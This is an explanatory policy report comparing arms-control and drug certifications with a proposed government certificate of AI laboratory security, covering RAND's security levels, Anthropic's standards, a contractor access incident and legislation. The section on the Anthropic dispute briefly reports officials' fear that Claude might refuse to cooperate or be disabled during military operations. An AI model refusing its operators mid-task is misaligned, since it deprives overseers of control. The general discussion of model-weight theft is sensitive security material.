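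The following year's decisions coincided with changes of government. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and in September Trump took Venezuela off the list of failures, citing the interim government's cooperation. Afghanistan, Bolivia, Burma and Colombia stayed on it, according to News' *Trump removes Venezuela from US list of countries failing to fight drugs* (2026). Colombia's newly elected conservative president, Abelardo De la Espriella, had taken office in August, and Trump wrote that the country's designation remained "solely due to the incompetence and chaos" of the previous government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump lifts Venezuela narco status and says Colombia may follow*. The United States cut no aid to Colombia and was adding some, according to Santos (2026) in *Colombia Stays on the US Drug Blacklist*.

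Trump's decisions in 2026 may reflect the law's 12-month test. Petro had governed Colombia for about eleven of the twelve months and Maduro had governed Venezuela for only about four, so it was reasonable to treat their countries differently. But relations with Washington improved at the same time as the reported cooperation on drugs, and an outsider cannot tell which persuaded Trump. To tell, an outsider would need a case in which a friendly government's performance got worse or a hostile government's improved.

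The longer record shows a political pattern in the penalties. The Congressional Research Service found that since 1986 the United States has, with a few exceptions, restricted aid only to adversaries that received little of it anyway. A foreign government on good terms with Washington has therefore had little reason to fear the consequences of a bad finding. This pattern does not prove that the findings were biased, because Congress expressly allowed the President to consider national interests when deciding on the penalty.

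### The yearly assessments of the nuclear stockpile

American law also requires technical officials to assess the country's own nuclear weapons every year and the President to forward their assessments to Congress. PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* reprints the current text. The heads of the three national security laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and the commander of US Strategic Command must assess each type of weapon in the stockpile. Each official covers the safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness for which he is directly responsible.

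These assessments are not certifications in the sense used for Pakistan or Iran, because a bad answer does not stop aid or bring back sanctions. Each official must state whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem and, if so, which test and why no alternative would work. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so a director who called for one would still start a major political dispute.

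The law sets out a path from the technical officials to Congress:

1. By December 1, each official submits a report to the Secretary of Energy or Defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body that coordinates the two departments' work on the stockpile.
2. By February 1, the two Secretaries send the President every report "without change", with any comments and conclusions of their own.
3. By March 15, the President forwards all of this to Congress and may add his comments.
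4. If he misses that date, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees themselves by March 30.

A Secretary who disagrees with a director can therefore say so but cannot rewrite the director's report. In the State Department's compliance report, by contrast, the offices agree on a single text, and readers learn of disagreements between them only if someone leaks them. Because of the briefing requirement, the President also cannot keep the directors' judgments from Congress by missing the deadline. Serious problems can be reported before the annual report is due. Under a related section of the U.S. Code, when the head of a laboratory or weapons facility reports a difficulty to the official in charge of the nuclear weapons program, that official has 10 days to send the report to Congress and the President with his comments.

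Each laboratory head must also set up a *red team* of experts, including people from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. The program's administrator may also set up a *dual validation team* of experts from the weapons design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. They get all the data from inspections of stored weapons and past underground tests, and run their own calculations and experiments. Another provision of the U.S. Code calls for mechanisms to give each laboratory "full and complete access to all weapons data" for this kind of review. A challenger who sees only the evidence the signer chose to share may miss the same problems as the signer.

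The benefit of a red team depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the director. Suppose a director would approve every sound warhead and 40 percent of defective ones. If a warhead is equally likely to be sound or defective, his approval raises the probability that it is sound from 50 to 71 percent. If a red team caught half the defects he missed and he accepted its findings, the probability would rise to 83 percent. But if the team relied on the same computer models as the director and missed the same defects, it would add nothing, however many experts it had.

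The law also requires each official to discuss anything that harms his ability to make an accurate assessment. A director might write, for example, that too few warheads of one type had been taken apart that year to support a firm conclusion. A one-line certification has no place for such doubts. State can express doubt about a foreign country's conduct through its scale of findings, but it does not have to explain what limited its own ability to judge.

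The directors have a stake in what they report, however. Their laboratories get much of their money from the weapons program, so a director might emphasize problems that would justify new facilities or a new warhead. He might also play down a defect in a warhead that his own laboratory designed. Congress therefore cannot correct for these interests by assuming that every report is too optimistic, because some may be too pessimistic. The reviewers come from laboratories that depend on the same program, and they know that the people they review may later review them. They could be lenient for that reason, although rivalry between the two design laboratories may make them stricter.

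Another weakness is how Congress learns of the red teams' objections. Each team gives its findings to the laboratory director, whose own report must contain "a concise summary" of them with a discussion. The director therefore decides how to describe criticism of his or her own assessment. Congress could judge the dispute better if it received the team's full findings unchanged, as it does the director's report.

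Congress once provided for a panel from outside the laboratories to review the directors' conclusions each year, along with the long-term adequacy of their process and the Energy Department's criteria for it. The law, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, called for a separate research center to organize the panel. Such a panel does not depend on a laboratory's reputation, though its members may have spent their careers in the same small profession.

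The rules are public, but the law requires every submission to Congress to be in classified form only, so outsiders cannot find out how often a red team changed a director's mind or whether a director ever asked for a test. The rules give good reason to think the procedure makes false reassurance less likely, but no public record confirms that it does.

### Design choices that affect what a signature is worth

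The cases suggest six things that lawmakers can change.

| Design choice | Likely effect | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|
| Fact or policy | The signer has less freedom of interpretation if the condition is a specific fact | The 1983 trial requirement for El Salvador, compared with a "concerted and significant effort" |
| Severity of the penalty | A total cutoff gives the signer a strong motive to find the condition met | The suspension of all military aid to El Salvador, compared with the later 30 percent |
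| Waiver | The signer can admit a failure without imposing the penalty, but can also make accusations cheaply | Colombia in 2025 |
| Who signs | An official who does not run the policy has less reason to adjust a finding to protect it | The stockpile assessments |
| Who sees the dissent | Congress can weigh objections if they arrive with the finding | Red teams, whose findings Congress receives in summary |
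| Outside check | Independent evidence can expose a false statement, and the prospect of exposure may deter one | Reporters at El Mozote and, much later, the truth commission |

The case for milder penalties and waivers is fairly strong, because the pressure to sign appears in Pakistan as well as El Salvador, and because Reagan accepted the facts of a Pakistani smuggling case once he could waive the penalty. The case for technical signers is weaker, because the stockpile process differs from the others in almost every respect. Its signers are technical experts, but they can also take the weapons apart, and they face no automatic penalty. If their reports are more reliable than a President's certification, any of these differences could be the reason.

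Some of the choices also conflict. Lawmakers can make a condition more factual by narrowing it, as they did with the trial in El Salvador and with the word "possess" in the Pressler amendment, but the certification then covers less, even though it is more reliable. They can reduce the pressure on the signer by allowing a waiver, but a President who never has to impose the penalty may stop caring whether the finding is right, and the country concerned may stop caring what the finding is. In the law on illegal nuclear exports, Congress at least required the President to explain each waiver in writing.

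An outside check is most useful while the person who signed the certification can still be held accountable for it. The reporters' accounts of El Mozote appeared before the first certification, but they had no official standing, and the administration could tell Congress that it had no evidence to confirm them. The truth commission had much more authority, but it published its findings in 1993, four years after Reagan left office and after the war had ended.

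## What is claimed and checked about AI laboratories' security today

A certificate of AI laboratory security would state that a company can protect its model weights from a specified class of attacker for a specified period. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a fairly detailed account of its defenses, but its security standard has excluded some of the most dangerous attackers. Several AI security bills were before Congress in late 2026, but as described in news reports, none would require a US official to tell Congress whether a laboratory can protect its weights.

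### What such a certificate would claim

Thieves steal model weights by copying them, so the company still has the originals. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, reports that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. A company that says nobody has stolen its weights may mean only that it has noticed no theft, so a certificate has to rest on a judgment about the company's defenses.

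A claim that a laboratory is secure has to name the attacker because defenses that stop ordinary criminals may do little against a foreign intelligence service. It has to state a time period partly because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An official could then truthfully say that the laboratory would probably defeat any single attempt, even though it would probably lose its model weights over 20 attempts.

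Copying also takes time. RAND assumes that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, and the minimum time needed to send them out over a network is

time = size of the weights / outgoing data rate

At one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days. If the hardware allowed only ten kilobytes per second, it would take more than six years, and the company would have much longer to notice. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would hamper legitimate work without stopping anyone. A thief might also compress the weights or carry them out on a disk.

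### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attacker that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Assurance | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Can likely thwart them | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Can likely thwart most attempts | Weights stored only on servers, not on local devices |
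| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Can likely thwart them | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Can likely thwart most operations | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | "Could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

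A certificate of SL5 would cover a much stronger attacker than a certificate of a lower level, but would give less assurance that the laboratory could stop that attacker. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It warned that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. An assessor therefore can't average a laboratory's scores, because a thief could steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly guarded server even if the main copy has excellent defenses.

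The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. So two competent assessors could inspect the same laboratory and reach different conclusions about SL4. RAND said its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

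RAND made minor revisions to the report in June 2024, and others have since built on its top security level, SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, published a first draft standard in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker as comparable to 1,000 experts spending years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and concentrate on work that has to begin years ahead, such as building secure facilities and influencing chip designs. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some protections, and that chipmakers' security models leave out physical attacks.

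The draft adapts the US government's rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. It replaces government clearances with company vetting and gives the company's chief security officer or a site manager the authority to approve the facility. A company could therefore approve its own defenses against the world's most capable spies. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough and ask whether companies need government help with it.

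A laboratory could also protect its weights perfectly and still lose the know-how to make them. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed a separate five-level scale for research methods, which someone can sometimes pass on in a short conversation. A certificate that covered only weights would not address the loss of these methods.

### What developers say about their own defenses

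In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, a lead author of the SL5 draft said that the levels laboratories have reached are "not publicly stated anywhere". She also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centers. A laboratory that kept weights on laptops would not meet even RAND's list for SL2. She did not name any company that did this, and practice may have improved since.

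Some developers use RAND's scale to set goals. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, for example, recommended higher RAND levels for models with more dangerous capabilities. Readers can learn from a recommended level how much security the company thinks a model needs, but not whether its defenses have reached that level.

Anthropic has made a more direct claim. In May 2025 it adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include a security standard meant to prevent theft of model weights, and released Claude Opus 4 under them (Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)). This standard differs from RAND's similarly named SL3 in how it treats insiders. SL3 is supposed to stop insider threats such as disgruntled employees. Anthropic's standard at first expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but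 on May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude insiders compromised by a state and all "sophisticated insiders". The policy in force that month also excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it announced it was applying the standard. As with the word "possess" in the Pressler amendment, someone who saw only the headline claim would not know what the standard left out. But Anthropic published the change with a marked-up copy of the policy, so outsiders could compare the two versions. The narrower standard may also have been more honest, since few companies could stop a skilled engineer with legitimate access who worked for a foreign intelligence service.

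In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3. They included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, planting fake weights to expose intruders, and having outside teams simulate attacks by insiders. An assessor could check each of these. A company can publish such a list without helping thieves much if it leaves out the sensitive details, as Anthropic did.

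Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a February 2026 rewrite, introduced published risk reports on the company's models, with rules on redactions and external review. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. This admission is probably reliable because it was against the company's interest. It is also more informative than a bare statement that monitoring was in place.

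The same report described an access-control failure in which a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for work outside their assignments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes.

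Anthropic says that nobody took model weights. The contractors could query the models, which is very different from copying the weights, though RAND counts attempts to imitate a model from its answers among the 38 methods. The incident is still evidence about the company's defenses, because its own monitoring apparently raised no alarm for weeks, and a spy would have been much less likely than a careless contractor to prompt a tip.

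### What outsiders have reviewed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized the company's analytical rigor and found that a staff survey the company cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. An outside reviewer can thus see a developer's argument and publicly disagree with it. But the review concerned the automation of AI research, so it does not show whether a spy could steal the weights. It also did not apply to Mythos Preview.

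In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer, although the company still selects the candidates.

A security review requires testing as well as reading a report. RAND's list for SL3 calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, which also tests what an insider could do. At SL4, the testers try to get the weights out and must have experience with intelligence agencies' methods. A company that commissioned such tests could publish the testers' names, the attackers they imitated and the parts of the system they could not examine. Without those details, readers cannot tell a serious attempt from a routine check that would satisfy SL2.

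### Disclosure and audit rules

State and European rules have mostly required developers to describe their security rather than prove it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. Each developer writes its own framework and may redact details to protect its security. No official approves the framework or tests the defenses, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The penalty gives developers a reason to avoid outright lies, but vague promises are hard to prove false.

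SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them quietly, the developer would not have to report it. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish a framework that covers cybersecurity.

Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company does what it says, for example by examining records of who had access to the weights. But if an audit measures a company only against its own framework, the company can pass without being secure against attackers the framework excludes. As introduced in 2025, two California bills also covered auditing and certification. SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify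 developers, and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. The code asks each company to specify which attackers its defenses are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. That statement is close to what a certificate would contain. But the company sends its safety and security framework to the EU's AI Office and has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

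On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor under the accord could examine how a company protects its model weights, but a company that limited the audit to other subjects would not be breaking any law.

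### What Congress was considering in late 2026

Congress had already addressed AI security through procurement. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act directs the Defense Department to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. Suppliers would have to meet these standards, but the section does not require an official to certify to Congress that a particular laboratory meets them.

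S. 5601 is the proposal closest to the certifications on Pakistan and Iran. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on the day of the White House accord. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would apply to companies that have or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The company, or the developer of a model it uses, must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years. These contractors would report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days.

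The interval is the same as in the Iran act, but under the bill the company would sign a statement about itself. It would have a motive to overstate its security because it would submit the information with its bids. It would also have to report any acute national security risk within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. Congress would therefore hear promptly about dangers that companies noticed and admitted. The bill also requires a report to Congress within a year, but the account mentions no regular official assessment of whether the companies' defenses work.

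The bill's coverage also depends on sales to the Pentagon. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May 2026, so the bill might cover Anthropic only through other large contracts. Theft of Anthropic's model weights could still be just as dangerous as theft from a company the bill covers.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on November 10 that, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The article does not mention any review of the developer's own defenses.

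The table sets these two bills beside other measures in Congress.

| Measure | Who would act | Main subject | Status in the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5601 | Contractors certify their own information | Security at large Pentagon AI suppliers, including protection of weights | Introduced September 29 |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | NSA reviews models | Dangerous capabilities | Introduced November 10 |
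| House defense authorization bill | Defense Department tracks incidents and flaws | The department's own AI systems | Passed the House July 22 |
| House intelligence authorization bill | NSA's AI Security Center, which would get a basis in law | AI threats, safety and security | Approved in committee |
| Reworked FRONTIER Act | Developers report and undergo audits | Safety incidents, and AI systems that help build new models | Being redrafted in November |

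The description of the defense bill's incident program comes from MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and the description of the intelligence bill comes from ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). Politico's report on the FRONTIER Act appears in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a monthly survey by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

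The defense bill could still change. In mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise between the House and Senate versions, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both versions expire if Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of the committees. Lau and colleagues report a push in November to add limits on chip exports to China to the bill. Those limits would restrict China's access to computing power but would not prevent the theft of an American model's weights.

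### Testing models and testing laboratories

Government bodies have mostly described tests of models. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, agencies are to develop a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to new models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners. The government could use that access to learn whether a model is good at breaking into computers, but not how well its developer guards it.

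Some government tests have come closer to examining a company's security. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. The UK AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. These tests covered what a user or hacker could do with a product. To test whether someone could steal a model's weights, testers would have to attack the company's internal network, staff accounts or data centers, preferably without most employees knowing.

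In April 2024, the NSA's AI Security Center and partner agencies published guidance on deploying AI systems. It recommends that organizations restrict access to model weights and store them in protected hardware, but it doesn't show whether any particular laboratory has done so.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He was speaking about models, but the argument is probably stronger for laboratories' defenses, because much of what the NSA knows about how foreign services break into networks is secret. An agency could also test a laboratory without the public knowing.

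A government review could create a new risk if the reviewers received copies of the weights. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. A certificate that covered only the company's servers would leave out the government's copies.

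## What a government certificate of AI laboratory security would have to contain

A useful government certificate would specify which attackers and systems it covers, and who tested the laboratory and when. It would also grade the result, record any dissent and expire on a fixed date. The arms control record supports most of these requirements, because an official certifying a laboratory, like one certifying arms control compliance, would rely on secret evidence, have an interest in the answer and give the public only a summary. But a laboratory differs from a foreign state, which makes some of these problems easier and others harder.

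### How far the comparison with arms control holds

The biggest difference from arms control is access. Pakistan refused independent verification of its enrichment plant, and American inspectors cannot visit Lop Nur without China's consent. A US company can open its data centers and records to government testers, and Congress could require it to do so. An official who certified a laboratory would therefore have much less excuse for incomplete evidence than Reagan had with Pakistan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends that auditors count it against a company if it denies access without good reason.

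A domestic company can also sue, whereas Pakistan had no American court in which to demand the evidence behind Bush's refusal to certify. In 2026, Anthropic learned the Defense Department's full written reasons for calling it a security risk only after filing a lawsuit.

In other respects, laboratory security is harder to certify than treaty compliance. A government that cheats on a treaty usually knows it, but a company may not know that someone has copied its weights, so even an honest company can give false assurance. Security also comes in degrees and can weaken quickly. A good test result could be out of date within an afternoon if the company copied its weights to a badly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

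Publication also carries a different risk, which is that thieves could use an unrepaired flaw in a laboratory's network if officials named it. When American officials named Russia's forbidden missile, they told Russia nothing new about the missile itself. Once a company repairs a flaw, however, publishing it usually does less harm, whereas a government may need to protect an intelligence source for decades.

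### "No known theft"

An official could truthfully write that there was "no known theft" of a laboratory's weights even if nobody had looked for one. A reader could easily mistake this narrow statement for a broader one, as with "possess" in the Pressler amendment.

The phrase is informative only if the company would probably notice a theft. Suppose thieves copied the weights of 20 out of 100 companies last year, and each victim had a one in four chance of noticing. Fifteen victims would then be among the 95 companies with no known theft. The phrase would lower a reader's estimate of the chance of theft at a given company from 20 percent to only about 16 percent. If victims noticed nine thefts in ten, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent.

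A certificate should report how well the company detects intruders. Testers could measure this by repeatedly trying to copy a planted file of fake model weights off the company's network and counting how often the staff noticed. The tests would cost money, and they would probably overstate the company's ability to catch a real spy, who can be more patient than a tester with a deadline. The certifying official might also have to keep the exact detection rate secret, since thieves could use it to estimate their chances of being caught.

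Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies, and they think there are probably many similar cases that the public does not know about.

### A penalty too costly to impose

If Congress barred federal agencies from using any model whose developer lacked a certificate, an official who found a leading laboratory insecure would cut off every agency that depended on its models. He would therefore have much the same motive to avoid the finding as officials had with Pakistan. He could avoid it by asking for another test or deciding that a gap lay outside the systems covered.

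The pressure can also reach technical staff. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96 percent of the parts of its 737 MAX airliner. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39 percent reported "undue pressure" from management. Commercial deadlines caused much of that pressure, and a severe legal penalty could easily add to it.

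Congress could start with a small consequence and increase it over time. A bad grade might require a repair plan within 30 days, block new contracts after 90 days and end existing ones after a year. The President could waive these consequences but would have to justify the waiver in writing. A rich company might still put up with a bad grade for months, giving thieves time to exploit its weaknesses, and a President could issue a waiver every year. The cases of Pakistan and El Salvador suggest that a milder penalty would work better here too, but no government has tested one on AI companies.

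### The Anthropic dispute and refusals on policy grounds

The public can easily mistake a refusal to certify on policy grounds, like Trump's on Iran in 2017, for a finding of cheating. The same confusion could arise over an AI company. In 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after they disagreed about contract terms. The designation did not assess how well Anthropic protected its model weights, but many people could have read it that way.

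The department had earlier been satisfied with Anthropic's security. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 the government also gave Claude its highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work.

Anthropic then refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models, on the grounds that they were essential to national security. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using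 Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

The department's full rationale was a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after the announcement. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms of service, and again when it began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. The government later backed away from this claim, because it was undisputed that the company could not access models once the department had deployed them. On August 27 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

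A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold a parallel designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the court applied a law covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, whereas the law in the California case concerns an "adversary". The majority found it reasonable to fear a loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, whatever Anthropic's motives, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

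The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

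The appeals court majority had a legitimate concern about reliability and contract terms, because a department that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the model will work. As the district court describes Michael's memo, it raised no concern that thieves might copy Claude's weights. Someone who heard only that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk to national security" could easily have concluded that spies had broken into its systems.

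A certificate of laboratory security should therefore cover only security. If officials object to a company's terms, they can say so in a separate statement or buy from someone else, as the district court said the department was free to do. Officials would lose the force of a single label, and conduct and security sometimes overlap. For example, a company that shuts out government testers raises a security question, and the official could record the refusal in the certificate.

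### When the government needs the laboratory it is fighting

A government has a motive to certify a laboratory's security if it depends on the laboratory's models, and a motive to refuse if it is quarreling with the laboratory. In 2026 the US government had both motives at once in its dealings with Anthropic. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed its chief executive about their contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The district court cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model.

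To interpret a certificate or a refusal, an outsider would therefore need to know which office signed it and what that office wanted from the company at the time. Anthropic's clearance, granted while relations were good, is weaker evidence of its security than the same clearance would have been during the dispute. The risk designation would have been stronger evidence of a risk if it had come from officials on good terms with the company.

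Congress would have trouble finding someone with no stake in the result to sign the certificate. The NSA is well placed to test a laboratory's defenses against foreign spies, but if it uses the laboratory's models, it has a reason to keep the company in good standing. To address this conflict, NSA staff could run the tests and someone who neither buys models nor negotiates with developers could sign the certificate. The testers' report could go to Congress unchanged, as the nuclear laboratory directors' reports do. Issuing certificates on a fixed schedule would stop officials from timing them to reward or punish a company. But an official with no stake in the models might also have little expertise or influence, and the President could still dismiss that official.

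### What the public text could leave out

Suppose an official publicly reports that "the laboratory met the standard at every site tested," but notes in the classified annex that testers could not examine a cloud provider's servers, which hold a second copy of the weights. The public statement is true, but most readers would assume the testers had checked every copy.

Congress could require officials to mark the classification of each paragraph of the annex, as they did in 2019, and to publish every paragraph marked (U), for unclassified. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company publish a summary of a private audit and the auditor attest that it is fair. The testers could do the same for a government certificate. They would have seen both texts, so they could object if the public one left out an important limitation.

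Both checks would take time, and an official who has to publish every (U) paragraph has a reason to mark more paragraphs secret. Much of the annex would also contain the company's trade secrets, which need protection but are not government secrets. Those paragraphs would need a separate mark, such as (P) for proprietary. The company should not make the final decision on which paragraphs get that mark, because it could use the mark to hide embarrassing results. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for redaction disputes.

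### A one-line certificate, rewritten

Larkfield AI is an invented company. If a Secretary sent Congress the single sentence "Larkfield AI adequately protects its model weights," an outsider would learn only that the Secretary was willing to sign it. The table shows how the Secretary could rewrite it. The possible grades are "met", "concern" (the testers had doubts they could not resolve) and "not met".

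| Field | Entry for Larkfield AI | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees; no finding on state hacking groups | The certificate gives no reason to think that Larkfield could stop a foreign intelligence service |
| Systems covered | All servers holding weights at the company's two data centers, and every staff account that can reach them; copies at a cloud provider excluded | Thieves might still get the weights from the cloud provider |
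| Test dates | March 1 to May 28, 2027 | Nobody has tested changes made since May |
| Tester | A named federal team and a named private firm, both paid by the government; neither had worked for Larkfield in the previous two years | Whether the testers had relevant experience, and whether they had a financial reason to please the company |
| Finding | Outsiders: met. Insiders: concern. All 12 attempts to copy out a planted file failed, but the testers could not try to bribe staff | The evidence on insiders is weaker, and a test involving bribery might resolve the doubt |
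| Dissent | One of five senior testers would have graded protection against insiders "not met", for reasons given in the annex | The experts disagreed, and about which part |
| Expiry | November 30, 2027, or earlier if Larkfield moves weights to a new site or discovers an intrusion | When to stop relying on the finding |
| Classified annex | 60 paragraphs: 22 (U), 15 (P) and 23 (S), for secret. The public text includes all 22 (U) paragraphs, and the testers attest that it is fair | How much the government is withholding; cleared members of Congress can check the count |

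The 12 failed attempts are only weak evidence that the laboratory is secure. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 12 fail is (1 − p)¹². A laboratory that would lose its weights in one attempt out of ten would therefore pass about 28 percent of the time, and one with p at 22 percent would pass about one time in 20. Real attackers may also be better than the testers. Brundage and colleagues point out that although an easy break-in shows that a company's defenses are weak, a failed simulation of a state attack does not show that a real one would fail.

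The Secretary could still lie in every field, but he would have to make several specific claims that others could contradict, and the named testers would have to stay silent for the lie to go unexposed. The single sentence would be less risky for him because nobody can say exactly what "adequately" rules out. This is an inference from the Pakistani and Salvadoran certifications, where vague or narrow wording protected the signer.

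### Grading how thorough the check was

RAND's five security levels describe how strong an attacker a laboratory could stop. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, with four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), for how thoroughly anyone has checked this, and they give rough cost estimates.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually spend a few weeks on one AI system and rely heavily on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
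| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months gathering direct evidence, including internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Stay for several years and may examine any system or decision | Collusion among several parties; tampering with their monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
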